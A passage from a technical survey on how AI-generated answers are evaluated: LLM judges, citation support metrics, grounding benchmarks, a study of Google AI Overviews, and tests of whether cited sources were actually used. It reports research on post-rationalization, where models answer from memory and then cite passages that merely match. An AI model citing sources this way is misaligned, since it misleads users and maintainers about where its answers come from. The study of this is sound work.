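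This result doesn't contradict Krumdick and colleagues. The errors came from altered passages, not from the models' own misconceptions, so the experiment could not test whether a model that gets a fact wrong when writing also misses the error when judging. It does suggest that judges are not especially lenient towards their own writing when they are given the evidence.

The judges still missed some errors. Across all nine combinations, they flagged 1,139 of the 1,371 cases (83%) in which an answer had adopted the false claim. They caught only two-thirds of the cases in which the answer gave both the true and the false value.

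The judges also raised 209 apparent false alarms, mostly on answers that took no definite position or pointed out conflicting evidence. They flagged their own answers less often here, by 4.3 points. The labels recorded only whether an answer contained the planted error, while the judges were looking for any error, so these figures don't establish that the judges were careless or biased. Reviewers examined 25 of the apparent false alarms and confirmed none. In some cases the answer had another real error, in others the label was wrong, and some were unclear.

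### Judging research agents

An agent's work is much harder to judge than an answer based on a few passages. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tests judges on agents' reports and on the records of their reasoning and searches. To make each test pair, a language model introduced one failure, such as an omitted piece of evidence or a misread search result, into a copy of an existing run. Two annotators checked that the failure was in the copy and not in the original. The test has 140 pairs for reasoning, 132 for tool use and 200 for final reports.

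A judge scores the original and the copy separately, and succeeds only if it gives the original a strictly higher score. Of 14 judges, GPT-OSS-120B had the highest success rate on the reasoning pairs (45.7%), and GPT-5.3-Codex had the highest on the tool-use pairs (54.5%) and the reports (47.5%). Chance level is not 50%, because a tie does not count as a success. Qwen3-32B succeeded on none of the reasoning pairs, almost certainly because it usually gave both versions the same score. The judges' main weakness is probably that they overlook the failure in the copy, rather than that they prefer the worse version.

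Judging one step or passage at a time raised scores. With a rubric, Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 24.1% to 55.4% on reasoning and from 32.5% to 56.9% on reports. GPT-5.4 rose from 37.1% to 55.7% on reasoning and from 38.0% to 55.3% on reports. Part of the gain may come from giving the judge the altered text directly, which an evaluator could not do without knowing where the error was. Judging everything at once worked better for faults that depend on the whole report, such as drifting off topic.

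Accuracy fell further when a judge had to pick the original from a group that also contained four to seven faulty versions. Systems often use model judges this way, generating several reports and showing the user only the one with the highest score.

### Agreement in healthcare

In Li and colleagues' review, a judge's apparent reliability varied with the task and the measure. Raw agreement with experts ranged from 66% to 96% in the 13 studies that reported it, with a median of 83%. Kappa ranged from 0.59 to 0.88 in ten studies, with a median of 0.78. The correlation between the judge's scores and experts' scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.94 in 13 studies. Agreement was usually higher for narrow factual checks than for subjective qualities in counselling.

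A judge can do well on ordinary material and still fail on altered material. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a kappa of 0.78 when checking medical concepts, but only 0.24 on concepts that researchers deliberately altered. This is worrying because such checks are meant to catch errors.

The choice of human standard can affect measured agreement as much as the choice of judge. In one study, a judge agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items but with the majority of experts on only 51%. The first measure is very lenient because, when experts disagree, almost any verdict matches one of them.

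### Remedies

The best-supported way to improve a model's judgments is to give it a correct reference answer. With human-written references, even the small Qwen 2.5 7B reached a kappa of 0.63 on pairs of answers to questions it could not answer. GPT-4o reached 0.16 on the questions it could not answer when it used its own answers as references. Krumdick and colleagues found that GPT-4o's answers worked about as well as human-written ones once people had confirmed that they were correct, so people don't have to write every reference. However, a judge that uses its own answers this way may become more lenient towards itself.

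Judges trained to reason, such as GPT-5 and the thinking versions of Qwen-3, follow references more faithfully. There is less evidence that reasoning helps a judge find errors when it has no reference. In the REFLECT tests, asking for reasoning helped stronger judges assess reports with a rubric, but gave mixed results on records of an agent's work.

Panels of different models are another common remedy. The models can vote, average their scores or discuss the answer, and a further model can review their verdicts. Li and colleagues found panels among the judges that agreed most with human reviewers, including a group of four models that agreed with them 96% of the time. But that group was scoring multiple-choice questions based on medical guidelines, an easier task, which may explain part of the result. Silva and colleagues cite one system that improved on a single judge by 8%, and another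 study in which reviewing several verdicts reduced position bias only modestly.

Panels help less when the models make the same mistakes, as Rao and Callison-Burch found they often do. If three judges are each wrong on 15% of answers and their errors are independent, their majority vote is wrong on about 6%. If each is still wrong on 15%, but all three are wrong on the same 10% of answers and their other errors are independent, the majority vote is wrong on about 11%.

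Evaluators can also have people check a sample of the verdicts and use the results to correct the overall score. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no such correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. The savings in the paper's experiments were smaller still. This limit applies to many tests of new models, which may be better than any available judge. It need not apply when a reference makes the judge more accurate than the model.

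People who check a model's evaluations also have to form their own opinions. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* warns that they can start approving whatever the model produces, a risk that Huang and colleagues' specialists also faced. It proposes instead that people take the lead in writing nuggets, while software matches these to the answers and spares people from reading similar text repeatedly.

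## Whether an answer is supported by its sources

A source supports a claim if someone who relied on the source alone would accept the claim. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues turned this idea into a test in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021). A claim s is "attributable to identified sources" if a typical reader would agree with the sentence "According to P, s", where P is the source passages that a system offers for the claim. The researchers told annotators to ignore whether the source was correct or trustworthy. The claim that *Frankenstein* came out in March 1818 therefore passes the test if the passage says so, even though the book came out in January.

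The test works only on a claim that makes sense by itself. If asked how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, a system might answer "He was 25 years old." An annotator has to expand this to something like "George Harrison was 25 years old when *Wonderwall Music* came out" before looking for support. Rashkin and colleagues had annotators read each output before seeing the source, because people who can see the source may use it to fill gaps in an unclear sentence. The annotators then judged the output as a whole, so it failed if even one detail was unsupported.

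Trained annotators agreed fairly well with each other. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance as kappa does, ranged from 0.69 to 0.79 on four datasets. Agreement between the annotators and two experts from the research team was lower, at 0.54 and 0.61 on two of the datasets. Most of the disagreements involved vague wording, and the experts were usually stricter.

Text written by people can also lack support in its sources. In a collection of news articles, only 54% of the understandable reference summaries were judged to be supported by their articles. Journalists had written these summaries as highlights for readers, and some seemed to refer to a picture or headline outside the article. A model trained to imitate such summaries could learn to add unsupported details.

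### True and supported

A claim can be true without being supported, and supported without being true. The four-sentence *Frankenstein* answer has one sentence for each combination.

| | The passage supports it | The passage does not support it |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | Mary Shelley wrote *Frankenstein*. | The first edition did not carry her name. |
| **False** | It came out in March 1818. | The publisher printed 2,000 copies of it. |

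The faults need different repairs. The sentence about the missing name needs a citation to a source that mentions it, such as Vareschi's article. The March date needs a better source. The claim about the print run needs to be corrected or removed.

Support also depends on which source the evaluator uses. If the evaluator used Vareschi's article instead of the passage, the sentence about the missing name would become supported and the sentence with the March date would become unsupported, but whether each sentence is true would not change.

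### Citation recall and citation precision

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined two measures for answers with citations:

citation recall = (statements that their citations fully support) / (statements that need support)

citation precision = (F + H) / N

N is the number of citations in the answer, and F is the number that fully support their statement on their own. H is the number that support only part of their statement, counted only when the statement's citations together support all of it and none does so alone. Precision is needed because a system would have high recall if it cited every page on the web after each sentence.

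Suppose a system gives this answer, with letters for its citations:

> Mary Shelley wrote *Frankenstein* (A). It came out in March 1818, without her name on the title page (A, B). The publisher printed 2,000 copies (C).

Source A is the retrieved passage. Source B is an article that mentions the anonymous title page but gives no month, and source C is a page about the novel that doesn't mention the print run.

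| Statement | Citation | Support | Counts towards precision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | A | Full | Yes |
| Date and missing name | A | Partial | Yes |
| Date and missing name | B | Partial | Yes |
| Print run | C | None | No |

The citations fully support two of the three statements, so recall is 67%. Three of the four citations count, so precision is 75%. The wrong month does not lower either figure.

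Liu and colleagues used these measures to audit four search engines that wrote answers with citations. In early 2023 they put 1,450 queries to each of Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat, and 34 crowd workers judged the answers. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of statements, and 74.5% of citations supported the statement they accompanied. YouChat lowered the first average because its citations fully supported only 11.1% of its statements, compared with 58.7% to 68.7% for the other three engines.

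The workers also rated how helpful each answer seemed before they examined its citations. YouChat had the lowest precision and the highest ratings for helpfulness, while Bing Chat had the highest precision and the lowest ratings. The correlation between precision and helpfulness across the four engines was −0.96. That is too few engines to establish a general rule, but Liu and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. Bing Chat often copied from the pages it cited, which made its citations accurate even when the copied text did not answer the question. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied statements about biological evolution.

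Checking one answer with citations took a worker about four minutes. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, automated the two measures in a test called ALCE. They used an entailment model φ, which returns 1 if a passage entails a statement and 0 if it doesn't. For recall, their program joins all the passages that a statement cites and runs the model on the combined text. For precision, it treats a citation c as irrelevant to a statement s if c does not entail s alone and the statement's other citations entail it without c:

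φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(C without c, s) = 1,

where C is the set of passages cited for s. If the citations together don't entail the statement, none of them counts.

On the *Frankenstein* example, this gives the same scores as counting by hand. But if the second statement also cited a source D that gives the date as March 1818, the program could remove either A or D without losing support. It would therefore mark both as irrelevant, although the statement needs one of them. Its precision on that statement would be 1/3, while all three citations would count under Liu and colleagues' definition. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method handles partial support poorly.

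When ChatGPT and GPT-4 answered questions from ELI5, the cited passages fully supported only about half of their statements. Automatic judgments matched human ones 85.1% of the time for citation recall (kappa 0.70) and 77.6% of the time for citation precision (kappa 0.53).

The metric was less reliable when a system used it to choose its own answers. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatic recall. On a set of ambiguous factual questions, this raised automatic recall by 8.6 points but human-judged recall by only 4.6. Some of the chosen answers probably benefited from the checker's mistakes. A system can also get almost perfect citation scores by copying the top search result and citing it, so ALCE reports correctness and fluency as well.

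### How automatic checkers work

An entailment model learns from pairs of texts, each labeled by whether the first text entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, the retrieved passage neither entails nor contradicts the sentence about the missing name. A checker for support usually treats both contradiction and the neutral case as "unsupported". It scores each pair, and a program compares the score with a threshold.

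Older entailment models struggled with generated text because one sentence may contain several facts, and the evidence for each may be spread over a document. *MiniCheck* (2024) describes a small checker of the same name, trained on artificial examples that target this problem. To create these examples, GPT-3.5 splits a claim into separate facts. For each fact, GPT-4 then writes two sentences that support it only when read together. For the fact that *Frankenstein* came out in 1818, these could be "The novel came out the year after Jane Austen died" and "Austen died in 1817."

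GPT-4 then writes a document that contains all these sentences and so supports the claim. It also writes versions with one sentence left out, and the program keeps those that no longer support the fact the missing sentence helped to support. MiniCheck learns from these very similar documents with opposite labels, which it can't tell apart by matching the general topic. A second method removes sentences one at a time from documents written by people.

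The best MiniCheck model had a balanced accuracy of 74.7% on ten collections of claims labelled by people, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4. Checking about 13,000 claims cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4. Accuracy varied widely between collections. MiniCheck reached 86.2% on one, but on answers to questions written by experts it reached 59.0% and GPT-4 59.2%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. MiniCheck also gives no explanation, so a user can't see which part of a sentence it found unsupported.

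### FACTS Grounding

Language models can also judge whether sources support an answer. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used three models as judges to score long responses. Each of the test's 1,719 prompts contains a request, a document of up to 32,000 tokens, and an instruction to answer from the document alone.

The judges first decide whether a response addresses the request. Suppose a user asks for the main advantages and disadvantages of wind energy, and a model replies that it is renewable and clean but has some challenges. The document may support every word, but the reply is too vague to be useful. The test disqualifies a response if all three judges find that it fails to address the request.

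Each judge then decides whether the document supports every claim that needs support. A response fails if even one of these claims is unsupported. A model's final score is the share of its responses that pass, averaged over the judges, with disqualified responses counted as failures.

For two of the judges, the best prompt asked them to label every sentence. In the prompt's example, the document describes apples as red and bananas as yellow. "Bananas are green" is labeled contradictory, "Bananas are cheaper than apples" is labeled unsupported, and "Enjoy your fruit!" is labeled as needing no support.

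Jacovi and colleagues compared the judges with human labels on about 400 responses. These are the results with the best prompt for each judge:

| Judge | Sensitivity (unsupported responses flagged) | Specificity (supported responses passed) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 89% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 44% | 95% |
| GPT-4o | 68% | 83% |

The judges therefore passed between 32% and 56% of the unsupported responses.

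These error rates affect the leaderboard. If a share g of a model's responses is really supported, a judge will on average report

g × specificity + (1 − g) × (1 − sensitivity).

For g = 80%, this gives about 87% with Gemini as the judge, 80% with Claude and 73% with GPT-4o. GPT-4o's responses to the public prompts received 87%, 79% and 72% from the same judges before any disqualifications. The judges' different error rates could therefore explain most of the spread between their scores.

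Averaging the judges does not remove the problem. With the same error rates, a model whose responses are supported 60% of the time would average about 71%, and one at 95% would average about 87%, so a real gap of 35 points would shrink to 16. The error rates may vary from model to model, so these figures are only a rough estimate of how much the leaderboard compresses differences. Judges also scored their own models' responses 3.23% higher on average, which is one reason for using several.

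In December 2025, Cheng and colleagues updated the test with a revised prompt and two new judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. They compared the judges' verdicts with human labels on 320 responses. The published rates imply that Gemini flagged 33 of the 68 unsupported responses and 42 of the 252 supported ones, while GPT-5 flagged 46 and 69. Both judges therefore flagged more supported responses than unsupported ones. Their macro-F1 scores, at about 65, were still the highest of the combinations tested.

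Newer models caught 83% of the planted errors in Selvam and Ghosh's test, but a planted value that contradicts the source is probably easier to find than a small unsupported detail in a long response.

### When checkers disagree

Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) built *FaithBench* from difficult cases. They took summaries by ten language models and selected passages whose summaries five popular checkers had often disagreed about. Eleven annotators then marked the parts of each summary that its passage did not support. Most of the annotators were specialists in detecting such errors. The collection has 660 summaries of 66 passages.

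The best checker, GPT-4-Turbo, had a balanced accuracy of 57.7%. GPT-4o reached 56.3%, and GPT-3.5-Turbo did worse than guessing, at 44.9%. The selection partly explains these scores, because when checkers disagree about a summary, some must be wrong. But MiniCheck played no part in the selection, and its three versions scored only 50.5% to 55.0%. These results come from hard cases, so they don't show how often checkers fail on ordinary text.

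The annotators found many of the cases hard too. When they worked independently, their agreement was sometimes no better than chance, but it improved greatly after discussion. They used two labels for borderline cases. "Benign" meant that the passage did not support the content but a reader would accept it as true or reasonable. "Questionable" meant that people could disagree about whether the content was unsupported. Agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.75 for clear cases but fell to 0.58 when questionable cases formed a separate category.

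A model's ranking can depend on whether evaluators penalize benign additions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked fourth of the ten models when only clearly unwanted content counted against it. It tied for seventh when benign and questionable content also counted, because it often added true facts that were not in the passage.

Later checkers did much better on these cases. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reports a balanced accuracy of 84.0% for OpenAI's o3-mini-high with a prompting method called FaithJudge. GPT-4o reached 79.5% with the same method, up from 56.3% with the plain prompt that Bao and colleagues used. The two studies cover slightly different passages, but most of GPT-4o's improvement probably came from the prompting method.

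### Where support is hard to define

**Inference across passages.** Suppose one passage gives Mary Shelley's date of birth as 30 August 1797, and another dates *Frankenstein* to March 1818. Together they support the claim that she was 20 when it came out, but neither gives her age. Gao and colleagues' program joins the passages, so it could accept the claim. MiniCheck normally compares a claim with each document separately and accepts it if at least one supports it:

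M(s) = max over j of M(D_j, s),

where M is 1 for "supported" and 0 for "unsupported", and D_j is one of the documents. It would reject the claim about her age if it judged each document correctly. Its designers note that a user could join the documents first, but they did not test it on evidence spread across several.

Even simple arithmetic may require outside knowledge. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of a source that lists the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes. To accept that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes, a reader must add the figures and know that these films make up the trilogy. Names cause similar problems. The experts rejected an answer about John Mayer's charity that annotators had accepted, probably because the source called the charity's founder only "Mayer".

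Evaluation methods differ on whether common knowledge needs a source. Liu and colleagues wanted a source for every statement about the world, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be obvious to another, and a system can get obvious things wrong. The sentence-by-sentence prompt in FACTS Grounding lets judges use world knowledge if it is "truly trivial". Bao and colleagues would probably call an uncited statement of common knowledge benign. All three rules are reasonable, but an answer stating that 1818 was in the nineteenth century could lose credit under one and not another. Recording common knowledge as a separate category would let readers apply the rule they prefer.

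**A claim stronger than its source.** Rashkin and colleagues' guidelines include an answer that dates the opening of the New York subway to "late 1904". The answer fails because its source gives only 1904. The subway did open in October 1904, so "late" is true but unsupported. According to the *Frankenstein* passage, Shelley had rewritten "much of the book" for the 1831 edition. An answer stating that she rewrote the whole book would use nearly the same words but go beyond the source. Checkers that rely on general similarity between answer and source are likely to miss such changes.

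**Sources in conflict.** If one source dates *Frankenstein* to January and another to March, MiniCheck's rule would accept both dates, because a document supports each one. The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports a real example. Google's AI Overview dated the Bob Marley Museum in Jamaica to 1987, although it opened in May 1986. One of the cited pages, from Wikipedia, gave both years, so a checker that looked only for a sentence containing "1987" would pass the answer. An answer that reports the disagreement avoids this problem, since the two *Frankenstein* sources together fully support the statement that one gives January and the other March.

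A claim can be supported by its source and still be false. Thomas Germain, co-host of a BBC podcast, published a blog post about a made-up hot-dog-eating championship, naming himself the winner. A day later, Google listed him first among technology journalists known for eating hot dogs and cited his victory. Even a perfect checker would pass the claim about his victory because the blog post supports it, so someone still has to judge whether the source is reliable.

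### Oumi's study of Google's AI Overviews

*Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes how the AI company Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews at the request of The New York Times. Oumi searched Google for the questions in SimpleQA, first in late 2025, when Gemini 2 produced the overviews, and again in early 2026, after Google switched to Gemini 3. Its software captured an image of each overview, converted the image to text and collected the cited passages.

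GPT-5 checked whether each overview answered the question correctly by comparing it with SimpleQA's reference answer, although Webb calls this judge GPT-4 elsewhere in the article. HallOumi++, a checker that Oumi built, then checked whether the citations supported each claim in the overview, including claims that went beyond the question.

For Gemini 3, Oumi could assess 1,609 overviews:

| Result | Overviews | Share |
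|---|---|---|
| Correct, and every claim supported | 630 | 39% |
| Correct, with at least one unsupported claim | 842 | 52% |
| Incorrect | 137 | 9% |

The citations supported 67% of the 4,876 claims in the overviews. This is higher than the 39% of overviews that were correct and fully supported, because an overview had about three claims on average and one unsupported claim was enough for it to fail. If each of three claims had an independent 67% chance of support, 30% of overviews would be fully supported.

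Oumi also compared the two versions of Gemini on 158 questions for which it had usable results from both. Correct answers rose from 89% to 94%, but the share of answers that were correct and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%. The share that were correct but had at least one unsupported claim rose from 37% to 56%. The Miami Herald article reports these last two figures as shares of the correct answers, but Webb reports them as shares of all 158. As shares of the correct answers, they would be about 42% and 60%. Support fell by either calculation, though 158 questions are only enough for a rough estimate of the drop.

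Some errors occurred even when Google had found the right page. One overview linked to the Classical Music Hall of Fame's website, which lists Yo-Yo Ma as a member, but said there was no record of his induction. Another cited a suitable tourism site about Goldsboro, North Carolina, but gave the wrong name for the river west of the town.

Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't reflect what people search for. A spokesperson said the study had "serious holes", and the company preferred SimpleQA Verified, its own corrected selection of the questions. Webb replied that a Gemini model's scores on the two sets differ by at most about three percentage points, and questioned whether Oumi should have to use Google's own dataset to test its product.

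Errors in the reference answers can affect the 91% figure for correctness, and therefore the 39%, but not the 67%, because HallOumi++ compared claims with citations rather than reference answers. Webb's reply doesn't answer the objection about ordinary searches, since both sets contain the same kind of question. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out that SimpleQA's makers chose questions that at least one model had failed, and meant them for models without internet access. Overviews might do better on common questions that many reliable pages answer. The Decoder also notes that the study didn't compare the overviews with ordinary search results, so it can't show whether people would be better informed without them.

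The support figures depend heavily on HallOumi++, which Oumi had not released, so outsiders could not repeat the test. Oumi also sells tools for building such checkers. Webb reports that a person checked HallOumi++'s verdicts on 25 accurate overviews and found no false positives and about 3% false negatives. These percentages presumably refer to claims, since 3% of 25 is less than one overview. At three claims per overview, the check covered about 75 claims, and finding no false positives among 75 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%. The sample included no inaccurate overviews. Judges in other tests made far more mistakes, so a larger independent check would be useful.

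The study also covered only part of what Google showed. Oumi kept an overview only if every citation linked to a specific fragment of a web page and Oumi could find those fragments. The 1,609 overviews it kept correspond to 37% of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions, and the excluded overviews might have had better or worse support.

HallOumi++ then read only the linked fragments, and Webb acknowledges that Gemini may have used other text on the pages or sources that Google didn't show. The Miami Herald article describes the unsupported answers as linking to websites that did not fully support them, but Oumi didn't check the answers against whole pages. If a fragment named Mary Shelley but the year of publication appeared two paragraphs later on the same page, Oumi would count the year as unsupported, even though a reader who opened the link could find it.

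## Whether the answer was drawn from the source it cites

Support is a relation between a claim and a passage, so anyone who has both texts can check it. A model relied on a passage if the passage helped cause the model to produce the claim. Citation precision and the other measures of support don't show whether the model relied on the passage, because a model that took the answer from the passage may write the same sentence and cite the same page as one that had learned the answer in training.

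*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes corroborative attribution, which identifies sources that support a statement, from contributive attribution, which identifies sources the model relied on to produce it. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024), Wallat, Heuss and colleagues apply this distinction to citations. They call a citation faithful if the retrieved document it points to both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. A model asked for the capital of Germany might instead answer "Berlin" from parametric knowledge and then look for a passage that agrees, which they call post-rationalization. If it cites a passage that names Berlin as the capital, the passage supports the answer but the citation is unfaithful, whereas a passage about Berlin's nightlife, cited because it contains the word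 "Berlin", doesn't even support the answer.

Some systems are designed to write the answer first and find sources in a separate step. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compares this design with writing the answer and citations together, and finds a trade-off between coverage and the correctness of citations.

### Changing the year in the source

To test whether a claim relies on the cited passage, an evaluator can remove or alter the passage, ask the question again and see whether the claim changes. Suppose a system answers that *Frankenstein* came out in 1818 and cites a retrieved passage. The evaluator changes "March 1818" in the passage to "March 1821" and leaves everything else alone.

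| New answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 1821 | The model took the year from the passage |
| 1818 | The model used its parametric knowledge |
| The passage gives 1821, but it was probably 1818 | The model read the passage and distrusted it |
| Another year, or none | Unclear |

Removing the passage is less informative, because a model that still answers 1818 can supply the year from memory but may not have done so when the passage was there. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, found 220 claims that Qwen2.5-7B could produce without any passages. When they altered the values in the passages, the model followed the altered text in 191 of these cases.

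One study tested six small open models on 800 factual questions each, with five retrieved passages per question. A program altered the passages by replacing a number, usually a year, that also appeared in the answer. Among the cases with a clear outcome, the models repeated the original value between 1.2% and 15.7% of the time. The rate generally rose with size among the five Qwen models, but Llama-3.1-8B had the highest rate. In most of these cases, then, the answer followed the altered passages, even when the result was absurd, such as one model's statement that the first iPhone came out in 1967.

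The four largest models attached citations to between 89% and 100% of the claims they made from memory, even though the passages no longer contained the claimed values. When the passages about *Smokey and the Bandit* gave the year as 1952, a model answered 1977 and cited three of those passages.

Abbas and colleagues also report that entailment models could not distinguish claims made from memory from other claims, with an average AUROC of 0.51. They argue that this is unavoidable, because a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. This holds in ordinary use, where an unaltered passage may support a claim whether or not the model used it. In this test, however, the altered passages contradicted the claims made from memory, so a good checker should have caught them. The low score mainly shows that these checkers miss wrong numbers.

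The test also requires changing every copy of the value. An early version of the program missed the passages' titles, so a model could still read the original year in a heading such as "2016 Summer Olympics". Fixing this and dropping questions that contained the value reduced Qwen2.5-7B's rate from 18.7% to 8.2%.

### Planting words in another passage

Wallat and colleagues tested the citation instead of the answer. They reasoned that adding irrelevant text to the input should not change a faithful citation if the answer stays the same. They used Command R+, which Cohere trained to answer from retrieved documents with citations, and had it use five Wikipedia passages to answer questions taken from Google searches. They then took a short statement that the model had given a citation for, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to a different document and ran the model again.

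| Document with the added words | Model cited it for the statement |
|---|---|
| Random document | 12% |
| Relevant document that the answer had not cited | 57% |
| Document that the answer had cited for something else | 55% |

The old statement reappeared in only 63% to 70% of the new answers. The 12% is 116 of the 936 answers in which the statement reappeared.

Wallat and colleagues conclude that post-rationalization is common, but their result shows only that the citations do not reliably indicate where the answers came from. The answers need not have come from memory, because a model could take a fact from the right passage and then choose its citation by matching words. The researchers also acknowledge assuming that the added words would not change how the model produced its answer.

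Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control:

effect = P(cites the passage | words added) − P(cites the passage | no words added).

In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. When the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead. For relevant passages that the answer had not cited, the effect was 9 to 15 percentage points on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and 3 points on a set based on web pages. These figures are far below 57%, but the two studies used different models and rules for choosing the words and counting the results.

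The control mattered most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. The original answers cited all of these passages. With the added words, the model cited them somewhere in its answer 79% to 90% of the time, so the addition did not raise the rate.

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model, mainly by rewarding correct final answers. None cited sources more faithfully than the original model, and one did slightly worse on one set of questions. The agents could not run their own searches in this test, so they might behave differently in normal use. A more charitable explanation for all these results is that a model citing a passage that contains the words may simply be following the instruction to answer from the passages.

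van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause inside Llama-3.1-8B. They ran each question once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, copied parts of the network's internal state from one run to the other, and measured how this changed the model's tendency to start a citation. Much depended on whether a name in the question, such as "Uganda", also appeared in the document. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences. Amplifying the parts of the network that promote citations restored over 90% of missing citations and barely affected the answers. In this model, at least, the decision to cite seems partly separate from the production of the answer.

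### Estimating each passage's influence

Context attribution methods estimate how much each part of the input contributed to an answer. The simplest, leave-one-out, removes one passage at a time and measures how much less probable the original answer becomes. This takes a separate run of the model for every passage. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how few runs are needed to estimate all these effects at once.

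Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, remove random combinations instead. They split the input into d sentences and describe each combination by a list v, where vᵢ is 1 if sentence i stays and 0 if it goes. If f(v) is the probability of the original answer given the remaining sentences, they fit

log[f(v)/(1 − f(v))] ≈ b + w₁v₁ + … + w_d v_d.

The weight wᵢ is the estimated influence of sentence i. The fitting procedure pushes most weights to zero because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. This reduces the number of runs needed. In one example, 32 random combinations were enough for 98 sentences.

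These methods can find a passage that the model misread. If a model answered that *Frankenstein* first came out in 1831, the sentence about the 1831 edition should get a high weight, even though it doesn't support the claim. ContextCite also identified malicious instructions hidden in a document as the strongest influence in over 95% of tests.

The methods work less well when the model can answer without the passage. Removing the passage then hardly changes the probability of "1818", so the passage gets a weight near zero even if it fully supports the claim. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, trained models on some documents and then gave them a mixture of passages from these and from unseen documents. They adapted four attribution methods, including ContextCite, to tell the two kinds apart. The best result was 52% correct, compared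 with 50% for guessing. A model trained on a passage may still rely on the copy in front of it, so this experiment tests whether the scores reveal what the model was trained on, not whether the model used that training to answer.

Abbas and colleagues tested more directly whether models used the passages. ContextCite performed near chance on Qwen2.5-7B, with an AUROC of 0.507. Measuring how much the passages changed the model's prediction at the disputed number worked better, with an average AUROC of 0.79 across the six models. But this measure mostly detected whether the model could already give the number without the passages. Claims from memory were also so rare that at most 45% of the claims flagged as coming from memory actually did.

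### Does the reader need to know?

One objection is that a reader needs only a reliable source that supports the claim. A historian who remembers that *Frankenstein* came out in January 1818 and looks up a reference afterwards has done nothing wrong, and readers can still check the reference. This objection seems right for someone checking a single answer.

Reliance matters more to people who maintain a system or expect to keep using it, because it helps predict what the system will do when its documents change. Suppose the publisher of the retrieved passage corrects March to January. A model that relies on the passage will change its answer, while one that relies on memory may still answer March and cite the corrected page. A support check could catch this error only if someone reran it after the correction. The same problem arises whenever a new document contradicts what the model learned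 in training.

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) provides some evidence from search agents. Without any tools, six models answered an average of 26.1% of a set of hard search questions when given four attempts at each. When they could search a collection that lacked the supporting documents, they answered only 6.2%. The paper attributes the drop to agents searching mainly to confirm their own guesses, though some may have held back a correct guess because they found no support for it.

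The researchers then wrote 335 questions that depended on obscure facts from the previous 90 days. Agents with search scored 25 to 40 points lower on these than on the older questions, although both sets took people about the same effort. The agents' ranking on the older questions did not reliably predict their ranking on the new ones.

### Where the counterfactual test misleads

When two passages state the same fact, altering one may not reveal whether the model relied on it. If both date *Frankenstein* to 1818 and the evaluator changes the year in only one, the model may take the year from the other. Altering both shows whether the model used the passages at all, but not which one it used.

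Methods that remove passages have the same difficulty. Suppose five passages all give the year, and the model answers "1818" with probability 0.95 if it sees at least one of them and 0.30 if it sees none. Leave-one-out gives every passage a score of zero, because the other four are always enough. Each passage's effect, averaged over all combinations of the other four, is 0.65/2⁴, or about 0.04, because it matters only when the other four are absent. ContextCite uses a different scale, but Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect it to have trouble with repeated information too. Shapley values average each passage's contribution over every order in which the passages could be added. They would give each passage an equal share of the 0.65, or 0.13, but *TracLLM* (2025) points out that computing them exactly is impractical for a large number of texts.

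Many systems choose words partly at random, so an answer may differ between two runs with the same passage. To avoid mistaking this variation for an effect of changing the passage, the evaluator needs to run each version several times. If the model answers 1818 in 18 of 20 runs with the original passage and 6 of 20 with the altered one, the estimated effect is 60 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 36 to 84. Abbas and colleagues avoided random variation by always taking the most probable next word, but users may see answers generated with other settings.

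A model may also have good reason to reject an altered source. Abbas and colleagues found that the models kept the original date more often when the false date was further from it.

| Size of the change | Qwen2.5-7B kept the original | Qwen2.5-14B kept the original |
|---|---|---|
| 2–5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18–40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120–200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

Changing 1818 to 1821 is therefore a better test than changing it to 1967. Even so, some models detect the change. In about a quarter of its answers in the main test, Qwen2.5-14B gave the altered value but added that it looked wrong. The researchers counted these answers as drawn from the passage. The model's rate of answering from memory was 13.3%, and leaving these answers out would raise it to 20.0%.

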